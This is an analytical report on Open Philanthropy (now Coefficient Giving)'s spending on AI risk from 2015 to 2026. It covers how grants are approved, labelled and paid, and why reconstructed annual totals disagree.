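# Open Philanthropy's AI spending: annual totals, division by purpose and grant sizes, 2015 to 2026

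## The funder, its money and what counts as AI spending

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organisation in San Francisco that studies causes, chooses recipients and directs donors' money to them. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It funds work on malaria, farm animals, housing policy and pandemics. Since 2015 it has also funded work on the risks from advanced AI: research on making AI systems safe, advice on governing them, and training for people who want to do either.

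Most of the funder's money comes from the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna, a former reporter, has run the couple's giving since 2011. Late in 2025 Forbes India put his personal wealth at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures and more in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which owns the money while the donor advises on where it goes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the funder had given away $7 billion by September 2026, most of it from the couple's fortune, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

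Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the funder directed in 2025, more than double their 2024 total, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is about a fifth of the money, but their share of the AI money is probably smaller, because the two funds that Forbes India links to these donors, among them the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, work on lead exposure and on economic growth.

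### Who decides and who pays

Entries in the public grant record, the list of grants on the funder's website, typically begin "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of". The word "recommended" is literal because, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most staff work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that generally pays no grants. The company sends a formal recommendation to another body, which runs its own legal checks, decides whether to make the grant and transfers the money.

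Four kinds of payer appear in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*:

- the Good Ventures Foundation;
- donor-advised funds, which sit at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust;
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc, a public charity;
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare organization" under US tax law, a type of body that may lobby more freely than a charity.

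Which of these payers makes a grant depends on the recipient and the work, because universities, foreign charities, individuals, companies and projects that involve lobbying each have different legal requirements. An American non-profit also has to show the tax authority that it draws enough support from the public. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, money from the donor-advised funds counts towards that test, while money from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund does not. Adding up the spending from Good Ventures' tax filings alone would miss every grant made through one of the other payers.

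The payers have exercised very little independence so far. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants its leadership conditionally approved were funded, and that in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked for a cancellation or a delay. Tuna chairs the board of the company that makes the recommendations, and Moskovitz sits on it. In practice, then, a recommendation is a decision to fund. Saying that the funder "directed" a billion dollars means that the payers gave that much on its recommendation, from whichever account.

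### From approval to payment to publication

Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for AI safety research. A grant like this normally starts with a conversation between the institute and a grant investigator, the staff member who will make the case for it. The investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, and if they like the idea, a full investigation follows. That usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time, or four to six months for a complex or multi-year commitment. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. If they say yes, the grant has conditional approval. The remaining steps are the paperwork, the formal recommendation to a payer, the payer's legal checks and the transfer.

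The funder has since shortened this approval process. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The same post describes a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute.

There are two ways to count the Mila grant. The *commitment* is the full sum the funder approves, $2 million, all of which counts toward the year of approval even if the recipient gets the money in parts. A *payment* is the money a recipient receives in a given year.

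Part of the gap between them is administrative delay. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American non-profits and for individuals, 40 days for non-profits abroad, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. The Coefficient Giving page is inconsistent about whether this period starts at conditional or formal approval. A grant to a foreign university approved after mid-October will therefore probably be paid in the next calendar year.

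Multi-year grants create a much wider gap between commitments and payments. In 2026 the funder's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The whole sum counts as a 2026 commitment, but if the money went out in equal yearly parts, a count of payments would show about $23 million in each of three years. Both counts are valid, but in a period of fast growth commitments will be well above payments, and a year with a few very large approvals will look more exceptional in commitments than the recipients' budgets would suggest.

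Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also uses "commitment" more loosely, to mean a budget set aside before all the recipients have been named. The funder committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and by 30 November it had financed 30 such grants, worth about $373.4 million. None of that money is for AI, but the example is a reason to check whether a large announced figure represents grants already approved.

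Publication is the last step in the grant process. The funder asks recipients to keep a grant private until the money has arrived, then confirms to them that it is public. Under the older process, described in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted a description, the investigator approved it, and the recipient sometimes saw it before it went online. The funder stopped producing these descriptions in mid-2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund now has a database of the vast majority of its grants. New entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, so the database always shows fewer grants for the latest months than were made.

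Each row of the grant table on Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page gave a title, a recipient, a focus area, an amount and one date. The table had no column for the payer, the payment schedule or the kind of work. Even the amounts can need careful reading. One written summary covers two grants to the Australian group Good Ancestors and gives only their sum, $580,236. Another includes a note that the funder later changed the amount.

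### The labels on AI money

The *focus-area label* is the category that the funder assigns to a grant, and it is the usual way to identify AI grants in the record. AI grants have several such labels, partly because the funder renamed its programmes and partly because some AI money comes from programmes that also serve other causes.

| Label | Size on the funder's page | Does it hold only AI grants? |
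|---|---|---|
| Potential Risks from Advanced AI (old name) | see next row | Nearly |
| Navigating Transformative AI (new name) | 570+ grants (2026) | Nearly |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | 1,080+ grants, over $350 million (about spring 2024) | No |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | 250+ grants, over $400 million (March 2026) | No |

The first two rows are the same programme under its old and new names. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* covered technical, strategic and policy work, along with efforts to bring more people into it. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* covers the same work and adds projects that would matter most if very capable AI arrives soon. Old grants now have the new label but keep the old wording. For example, a July 2024 grant of $300,000 to a Canadian think tank, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International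 Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*, has the new name in its tag and the old one in its description. Searching for only one name could therefore miss grants, and merging two lists carelessly could count them twice.

Open Philanthropy groups AI and biosecurity under global catastrophic risks (GCR), which are dangers that could harm people worldwide. Its capacity-building programme, once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", supports people who want to work on such risks, "with a special focus on biosecurity and risks from advanced AI" (Open Philanthropy, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*). Some of the programme's money supports the effective altruism movement in general, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others.

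The last label belongs to a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* preserves a copy of the fund's page, which names the head of GCR capacity building as its director. The fund does not seem to be just the capacity-building programme under a new name, because it has far fewer grants than the programme had two years earlier but a higher dollar total. Perhaps the funder moved many grants to other funds, merged small ones into single entries, or both. Either way, the two totals cover different sets of grants and are not interchangeable.

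The label on a single grant can also be misleading. The table on the biosecurity page included $2,320,000 for Global Shield, a group that lobbies governments on global catastrophic risks in general, but the grant's listed focus area was AI. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre devoted entirely to the safety of advanced AI, was funded under GCR capacity building. A total based only on the AI label would therefore include the full Global Shield grant but omit the one to the London Initiative.

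### Three purposes

Sorting the money by the kind of work it pays for cuts across the labels.

*Technical grants* pay for research on making AI systems safe or on measuring their dangers. The $2 million for Mila is a plain case.

*Governance grants* pay for research, advice and advocacy on laws, standards and institutions for AI. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He put the money into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The entry lists this as a gift rather than a grant, which does not affect the totals.

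*Field-building grants* pay for training, careers, events and organisations that bring people into the work. One example is the grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI safety. The funder later revised the amount in this entry. The grant is labelled GCR capacity-building, as are many field-building grants, though the AI fund also pays for some field-building grants.

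Many recipients do more than one of these things. The Center for AI Safety, which works on research, field-building and advocacy, received $1,866,559 for general support, which it may spend on any part of its work. Assigning that grant to a single purpose is a judgement call that can't be checked against the record.

### Grants and investments

The funder says it makes both grants and equity investments, but a list of grants leaves out the investments. Unlike a grant, an equity investment buys shares in a company, and those shares may later be worth far more than they cost, or nothing.

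The couple's best-known AI outlays include a grant and an investment. In 2017 they gave $30 million through their foundation to the non-profit OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Neither they nor the foundation owns any part of OpenAI, according to Forbes India. In 2021 Moskovitz took a stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by investing in its $124 million funding round. By mid-November 2025 that stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, so that any large return would go back into philanthropy and to avoid any suspicion of a conflict of interest. Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, so the estimate is out of date.

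*AI spending* means grants and gifts meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It includes the $30 million for OpenAI but excludes the Anthropic stake, whether measured at its purchase price or its later value. It also excludes the salaries of the funder's own staff, which are not grants, although some staff spent years on AI research.

The funder now regularly invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder's standard practice from October 2026 is to give any shares it receives from these investments to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work credibly independent. Money invested in AI safety can therefore become malaria funding years later, with neither the investment nor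 the donation appearing in the AI grant record. A company's name in that record doesn't mean the funder invested in it, because the funder also makes ordinary grants to companies for charitable projects.

### The present scale

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to what it calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a description that does not mention governance. Its September 2026 post has no total for the year to date, but the funder had committed $352 million in August alone and expected to pass $1 billion by the end of the year.

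## How annual totals are reconstructed, and why they disagree

The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 comes from its own accounts, and the post announcing it doesn't list the grants included. Anyone who wants to check that figure or find one for an earlier year has to work from the public grant record, which means picking out the AI grants, assigning each one to a year, removing double-counted money and adding up the rest. Each step involves a choice, so two people can reach totals that differ by a factor of two without either making a mistake.

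The best-known attempt is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. It contains the often-quoted figure of $46 million for 2023. McAleese wanted to show people seeking funding who the funders were, so he covered the whole field and not only Open Philanthropy. He ran a script over the grant databases of the large funders, added up the results by year and put them in one bar chart.

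He defines AI safety as research on reducing the risks from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's survival. He excludes work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. In practice he counts more than research. His examples of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants include $4.0 million of general support for the Center for AI Safety, which also does advocacy, and $245,000 for SERI MATS, a mentored research programme for newcomers.

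### Picking out the AI grants

For years the record was a single downloadable table that could be filtered by focus area. In 2022, filtering it this way would have missed 97% of the grants, because the website showed 107 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" but the downloadable file showed only three. A change of name may have been part of the cause. An early copy of the file uses the label "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which an exact search for the shorter form doesn't find.

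Even with the right spelling, the filter misses AI grants filed under other labels, such as the one to the London Initiative for Safe AI. The label can also change between two grants to the same recipient. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, received $1,186,000 for "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction" under the AI label in August 2015 and $100,000 of general support under the broader GCR label in March 2016.

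Searching the titles for a keyword is worse. A search for "policy" in the titles of the 2025 grants missed at least five AI policy grants of more than $1 million each, including those to the Center for a New American Security, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

The funder now keeps a separate database for each of its funds, so an AI total depends on which funds are counted rather than which labels. Navigating Transformative AI clearly belongs in the total. The fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity programmes is harder to classify. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, it pays for academic research, fellowships and career support, and also for projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Much of this work, though not all, serves AI safety, so including the whole fund makes the AI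 total too high and leaving it out makes the total too low. Avoiding both errors requires reading several hundred entries and judging each one.

### Giving each grant a year

The record has one date per grant, and McAleese counts the full amount in the year of that date, so his totals measure commitments rather than payments. He says this is why Open Philanthropy's totals vary so much from year to year. His example is a five-year, $11 million grant made in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

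A few weeks' difference around New Year can change annual totals as much as a payment schedule can. The record lists grants to four global health charities (the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, the Deworm the World Initiative and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative) in December 2014. The four next appear together in January 2016, with grants worth $44.4 million. These look like the 2015 year-end grants, but a calendar-year count puts them all in 2016. None of this money was for AI, but an AI grant approved in December can also end up counted in the following year.

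Some reconstructions also adjust for inflation, one to 2020 dollars and another to 2025 dollars, so their totals for the same year will differ from each other and from the unadjusted sum even if they include identical grants.

### The Epoch AI renewal

The three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI shows how much annual totals depend on the year to which a grant is assigned. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists the larger donations it has received, shows $22,732,096 from the funder for October 2026, about a third of the renewal.

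The $22.7 million October entry is very probably an instalment of the $68 million renewal, though Epoch doesn't call it one. The funder says that the renewal is more than double its previous four years of support. Epoch's page lists eight earlier grants from the funder, from June 2022 to July 2026, which total $25.1 million. The $68 million is 2.7 times that sum, but the October entry is less than it and so can't be the whole renewal. The timing also fits, since the funder announced its recommendation in September and a few weeks between approval and payment is normal.

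The later payments may still be unequal, or Epoch may have listed one year's share of a sum it received in full. The table assumes three equal payments, and the last row also assumes that the three years begin in October 2026.

| How to count the Epoch renewal ($ million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: everything in the year of approval | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment: three equal yearly instalments | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 |
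| Use: spread evenly over 36 months | 5.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.0 |

Epoch also received two smaller grants in 2026, totaling $3.34 million. Its total from the funder for the year is therefore $71.5 million in commitments or $26.1 million in payments. The $45.5 million difference is about the same as McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023.

The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab. If the funder pays this in two equal parts, the Epoch and Redwood grants alone make 2026 commitments about $80 million higher than that year's payments.

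The choice makes little difference for a one-year grant. McAleese's list and Epoch's page both show $6.9 million for Epoch in April 2023. A recipient's own list is therefore a useful check on the record, but the two can differ when the funder approves several years at once. The CHAI example suggests that the record will show Epoch's renewal as a single entry of about $68 million. Adding Epoch's later instalments to that entry would count the same money twice.

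### Counting each dollar once

Double counting mostly affects totals that combine several funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects money from donors and passes it on in small grants, many of them to individual researchers. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023. A chart that includes both Open Philanthropy's grant to the LTFF and the LTFF's grants to researchers counts some dollars twice. McAleese avoided this by removing the grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's data.

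That is right for a total of the whole field but wrong for one funder's total, because Open Philanthropy did give the $3.1 million. A single funder's total should include its grants to other funds, not what those funds do with the money. McAleese estimates that about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants relate to AI safety, so if his $46 million for 2023 comes from the same data as the chart, it is too low by roughly $2 million, or less than 5%.

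Annual totals are harder to reconstruct when donors share the cost of a programme. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy provided $5 million. McAleese counts the programme's full $10 million for 2023 as academic funding. Adding that to Open Philanthropy's grants would count its share twice if those grants already include its contribution to the programme.

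People who compile wider totals of effective altruism funding have had the same problem with GiveWell, because Open Philanthropy paid for part of some GiveWell grants. Removing all of those grants from GiveWell's total would also remove other donors' contributions.

More of the funder's grantees now make grants themselves. One is BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety and began making grants in 2026. Their grants don't affect the funder's own total, but they matter for any estimate of its share of the field's funding.

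Duplicates can also come from combining two lists of the same grants. Berger (2025) explains in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's database was "almost totally redundant" with the one that Good Ventures publishes. Merging the two without matching their entries would nearly double the total. Grants to individuals became harder to match in 2023, when Open Philanthropy stopped naming most of these recipients and removed some names from older entries.

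Totals can also disagree because of arithmetic errors. In the comments on McAleese's post, a reader offered a table of funders with a total of $169 million, and another reader pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million.

### Grants that appear late or never

Open Philanthropy wrote that it published "almost all" grants. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says "the vast majority". Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* tells recipients that it adds basic information about all grants to its record by default. These statements are compatible, but they are about the number of grants. If the missing grants were big, a record containing 95% of the grants could still lack much more than 5% of the money.

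Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for leaving a grant out of its public record. Some recipients live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charities. Some work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. Others ask for privacy. The second reason probably applies more often to governance grants than to technical research, so the public record may understate the governance share of AI spending.

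Late publication is a more common problem. The usual lag is a few months, but the funder sometimes waits longer, until the recipient has sent out a press release or built a website. New organisations are the most likely to need that time, and the funder now deliberately helps to start them. Under the older system, staff could also fall behind in writing the grant pages.

Revised amounts, like the one for ARENA, make the total depend on when the data was downloaded. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, which describes a grant to a network of students and professionals in Cambridge, England, says the amount "was updated in May 2025" but doesn't give the earlier amount. Copies of the record downloaded in April and June of that year would have produced different totals, and someone with only the June copy couldn't have calculated the difference.

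Grouped entries, such as the single page for all grants in Open Philanthropy's university organiser fellowship, cause less trouble. They make the number of grants unreliable but don't change the annual total unless the group spans more than one year. The record also includes some contracts for grant-like work, such as publicly available research, but leaves out others.

The largest omission Open Philanthropy has acknowledged is money from other donors. Berger, its chief executive, wrote in March 2025 that its database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. Open Philanthropy generally left out grants it had advised other donors to make, to avoid taking undue credit for them. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Berger said the organisation was considering changes and might drop the database altogether.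 The separate databases for each fund may treat other donors' money differently, which would make the record for recent years more complete than the record for 2024.

### Was half of the 2025 money missing?

In the second half of 2025, people who track effective altruism funding discussed whether it had been falling since 2022. The discussion started from a chart, based on published grant databases, that suggested a steady decline. Its maker knew that the 2025 data were incomplete and scaled them up. For instance, GiveWell's data seemed complete to the end of June, so he dropped later grants and doubled the first-half total.

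A commenter then pointed to another thread indicating that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its GCR spending for 2025. The chart's maker replaced the Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025 with higher ones that allowed for unpublished and not-yet-published grants, and added several funders missing from the first version. These changes removed the decline, and he withdrew the conclusion. He warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were not comparable with those for earlier years, which still included published grants only.

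The estimate of "half" was a suggestion about the database at one moment, and it covered biosecurity and capacity building as well as AI. It didn't separate grants that would appear later from grants that would never appear. The scale is plausible, though. The funder later counted $416 million in AI and biosecurity commitments for 2025, so a record that lacked half of them would have been more than $200 million short.

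Scaling up a partial year gives an unreliable annual total when spending is this uneven. Doubling the total for the first six months of 2026, for example, would not account for the $352 million that the funder committed in August alone.

Copies of the grant record can be more out of date than the record itself. One website that lists grants from several funders showed none from Coefficient Giving after September, although the funder's own pages had newer entries. The site also listed some very small grants that were errors in reading the data. Its maintainer fixed both problems when users reported them, but anyone who had already copied the data still had the errors.

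### The rival totals for 2024 and 2025

The 2024 total of about $64 million attributed to McAleese is unconfirmed because it doesn't appear in the text of his updated post. He added the 2024 data to the chart and a linked spreadsheet, but the latest Open Philanthropy total in the text is $46 million for 2023.

| Year | Total | Who counted, and how | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $64 million (unconfirmed) | Attributed to McAleese; public record as of January 2025 | AI safety grants, without those to the LTFF |
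| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving; its own commitments | "Technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving; its own commitments | The same |
| 2025 | About $400 million in 226 grants | A count of the public record in mid-2026 | Navigating Transformative AI and GCR Opportunities |

If the $64 million is right, the funder's own total for 2024 is 2.6 times as high. Multi-year grants don't explain the gap, because McAleese and the funder both count commitments. Late publication explains part of it. If all of the last three months of 2024 were missing when McAleese made his update, and spending was even through the year, the full-year figure would be about $85 million. If other donors also supplied 15% of the AI money and none of it was in the record, the figure would rise to about $100 million. The assumption about other donors is generous,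 because the known funds for them were for different causes.

About $68 million of the gap still remains. Adding back the grants to the LTFF would account for only a few million, if they were about as large as in 2023. Most of the rest is probably field-building that the funder labelled as capacity-building, and grants that it published much later or not at all. The capacity-building programme had given over $350 million by about spring 2024, so it could easily have contributed tens of millions in one year. But no public source shows how much of its 2024 money went to AI, so it is unclear how much of the $68 million comes from a difference in scope and how much from grants missing from the record.

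For 2025, by contrast, the public total is about $49 million higher than the one the funder reports, although most of the usual explanations would make it lower. Unpublished grants reduce the public total, as does any money from other donors that the record omits. Delays between a grant's approval and its date in the record probably reduce it too. Spending was growing fast, so grants approved in 2025 but dated 2026 were probably worth more than those approved in 2024 but dated 2025.

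Scope is therefore the likely explanation. The public count includes everything in the GCR Opportunities fund, some of which supports effective altruism and other work that isn't about AI. It also includes the governance grants in the AI fund, which the funder's total might not cover. If some AI grants were still unpublished in mid-2026, the difference in scope must be larger than $49 million.

In late 2025, the public record may have lacked half of that year's GCR money, but by mid-2026 it contained about $400 million for 2025. Much of the missing money had probably been published late rather than kept secret. There is no similar recount for 2024, so the $64 million still reflects only what had been published within weeks of the year's end. Multiplying old public totals by 2.6 to estimate the true ones would be a mistake, since the same procedure gives a multiplier of about 0.9 for 2025.

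Comparing the funder's totals with other figures depends most on whether they include governance grants, which the funder's description of the totals doesn't mention. The post announcing them gives the Epoch renewal as an example of growth in the funder's AI safety work, and in 2025 Berger listed Epoch among the grantees of the AI governance and policy team. So the totals may include at least some of that team's grants. If they don't, the funder's full AI spending exceeded $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, by an amount it hasn't stated.

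## Annual totals from 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy committed about $1.2 million to AI work in 2015 and about $46 million in 2023. Spending didn't climb steadily between those years. It shot up in 2017, fell back in 2018, and did the same again in 2019 and 2020, before another jump in 2021. Five grants produced nearly all of this movement:

- $30 million to OpenAI in 2017;
- $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington;
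- another $8 million and about $39 million to CSET in 2021;
- $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, also in 2021.

### The yearly series

Grilo's *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), an analysis done as a paid work trial at Epoch, is the best starting point for the years up to 2021. Grilo converted the amounts of the 107 grants listed on the funder's website under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the seven annual totals from 2015 to 2021.

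That line can be used to estimate the totals. A fitted line always passes through the average of its points, so its height in the middle year, 2018, equals the average annual total. Grilo's line rises by $9.34 million a year and gives a forecast of $105 million for 2025, including inflation of 1.75% a year. Removing the inflation and following the line back to 2018 gives an average of about $31 million, as does working back from the 2030 forecast. The total for the seven years is therefore about $216 million.

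The five large grants account for $143 million of this. That leaves roughly $73 million for everything else, and the slope of the line implies that most of it came in the later years. The estimates below assume that these other grants grew by the same amount each year from 2016. As a check, a line fitted to the estimated totals has an R² of about 47%, close to the 42% that Grilo found for the real ones. (R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for.)

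| Year | Total ($ million) | Basis | Largest known grant ($ million) | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Public record | Future of Life Institute, 1.2 | 100% |
| 2016 | about 6 | Estimate | – | – |
| 2017* | about 38 | Estimate | OpenAI, 30 | about 80% |
| 2018 | about 11 | Estimate | – | – |
| 2019* | about 68 | Estimate | CSET, 55 | about 80% |
| 2020 | about 15 | Estimate | – | – |
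| 2021* | about 76 | Estimate | CSET, 39 | about 50% |
| 2022* | 72.3 | Public record | A group of AI alignment projects, 14.5 | 20% |
| 2023 | about 46 | McAleese | Epoch AI, 6.9 | 15% |

All amounts are commitments, not adjusted for inflation, and an asterisk marks a year for which sources disagree. The totals through 2022 count only grants labeled AI. The 2023 total covers McAleese's selection of AI safety grants, excluding those to the Long-Term Future Fund.

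The estimate for any single year could easily be off by $5 million or more, but it is much more certain that spending was lower in even years and higher in odd years from 2016 to 2021. Even if all the money not tied to a known grant had gone out in 2016, 2018 and 2020, those three years together would total only about $65 million. Known grants alone come to $34 million in 2017, $57 million in 2019 and $59 million in 2021.

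The nine annual totals add up to about $334 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending at about $336 million. It doesn't give an end date for that sum, but its latest annual figure is for 2023, so the two totals probably cover the same years. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy reported "$370+ million" and more than 240 grants under the AI label. That higher figure could include grants from early 2024 and grants published late. These comparisons support the overall sum but can't show whether the estimates put the right amount in each year.

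The number of grants rose later than the money did. The 107 grants Grilo counted average about 15 a year, while the public record lists 47 for 2022 alone.

### The grants behind the peaks

Open Philanthropy's first AI grant added $1,186,000 to a Future of Life Institute competition for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The institute asked for proposals in the first half of 2015 and planned to award about $6 million, the first part of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk was paying for. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* confirms the amount of Open Philanthropy's grant and dates it to August 2015. The institute later received four general support grants totalling $550,000, the last in 2019. These aren't in the series because Open Philanthropy filed them under global catastrophic risks.

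The OpenAI grant was 25 times as large. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the grant provided $10 million a year in general support for three years and began a partnership between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy published an explanation of the grant mainly because of its size and unusual structure.

According to McAleese, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated worldwide AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. That is less than one year's instalment of the OpenAI grant, so the centre must have left out most or all of the grant, perhaps because it was estimating what safety organisations spent rather than what funders promised.

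The next peak came from a grant to CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 under the AI label. The grant funded the creation of CSET. Dewey Murdick, who later became its director, called that first funding "basically a risk" in an article on CSET's website.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a different estimate for 2019. It used Open Philanthropy's grant database and concluded that the whole effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety that year. The CSET grant alone is larger than that, so the figure makes sense only if 80,000 Hours counted only part of the grant, such as one year's worth, or didn't classify it as AI safety.

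All of CSET's support is labeled as AI spending, but there is a case for leaving some of it out. CSET studies how emerging technologies affect national and international security, which is a wider subject than the risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures described CSET's extra $8 million as particularly for work on security and AI, which implies that CSET did other work too.

CSET's large 2021 grant is about $39 million in the public record and $42 million in the article from CSET. According to the article, this was CSET's third round of funding and brought its total above $100 million. Both amounts are consistent with that total, because the three grants add up to $102 million with the lower amount and $105 million with the higher one. The series uses the lower amount because it comes from the funder's list. Using the higher amount would raise the 2021 total by about 4%.

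The $11 million grant for CHAI was about a seventh of the 2021 total. It would have been the largest grant of the year in 2016, 2018 or 2020, if the estimates for those years are roughly right.

### Spreading the large grants over their terms

All five grants paid for several years of work, but the series counts each in full in the year it was approved. Spreading each grant over the years it funded gives a better idea of how much support the recipients had at any one time.

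The table below divides each grant equally among calendar years, beginning with the year of the award. This matches the published terms of the OpenAI grant. The original CSET grant covers 2019 to 2023, and the CHAI grant covers 2021 to 2025. CSET expected the $39 million grant to sustain it through 2025, so the table also divides that grant over five years. It spreads the $8 million addition to the original CSET grant over that grant's three remaining years.

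| Year | Five grants, counted at approval ($ million) | Five grants, spread | All AI grants, counted at approval | All AI grants, with the five spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2017 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| 2018 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| 2019 | 55 | 21 | 68 | 34 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| 2021 | 58 | 24 | 76 | 42 |

When each grant is counted in the year it was approved, the annual total changes by an average of $39 million from one year to the next. When the five grants are spread across years, the average change is $9 million, about three-quarters less. Most of the remaining change is growth, and the total falls only in 2020, after OpenAI's last instalment.

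This result depends partly on the assumption that the other grants grew smoothly, which hides any swings in them. The columns for the five grants don't depend on that assumption. Their yearly changes add up to $228 million when each grant is counted in the year it was approved and $44 million when it is spread over time, a drop of about four-fifths.

Spreading also brings the 2019 total closer to the estimate from 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy's $34 million would fit within the estimated $40 million for the whole movement, though 80,000 Hours may not have used the same method.

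A complete version would also spread the smaller grants across the years they cover. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Open Philanthropy also lists between $1 million and $2.3 million for each class of its machine-learning research fellowship from 2019 to 2022, and the funding for the 2022 class supported 11 people over five years. Spreading grants of this size would move about a million dollars between years, too little to change the overall pattern.

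### 2022 and 2023

The largest entry for 2022, $14.5 million, is for a group of deep learning projects on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $13.3 million to study trends in AI and their effects, and Redwood Research received $10.7 million. Together these three entries make up 53% of the year's money, a smaller share than a single grant had in 2019.

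The data available during 2022 could easily have given the opposite impression. *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet of grants from several funders, appeared that August. A commenter calculated from Open Philanthropy's downloadable file that the organization had given only $1.8 million to AI so far that year, all for the fellowship. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November, had given more than ten times as much.

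The spreadsheet's compiler replied that the labels were misleading. On the website, a grant could have both the AI label and a broader one called "Longtermism", but the file kept only one. The file therefore listed a March grant of over $13 million, almost certainly the one to MIT, as longtermism and not as AI. This is probably also why the file lacked nearly all the AI grants that Grilo found on the website. The funder had also published its grants only up to about June, which made the problem worse. The record now has about $59 million in AI grants dated January to August 2022.

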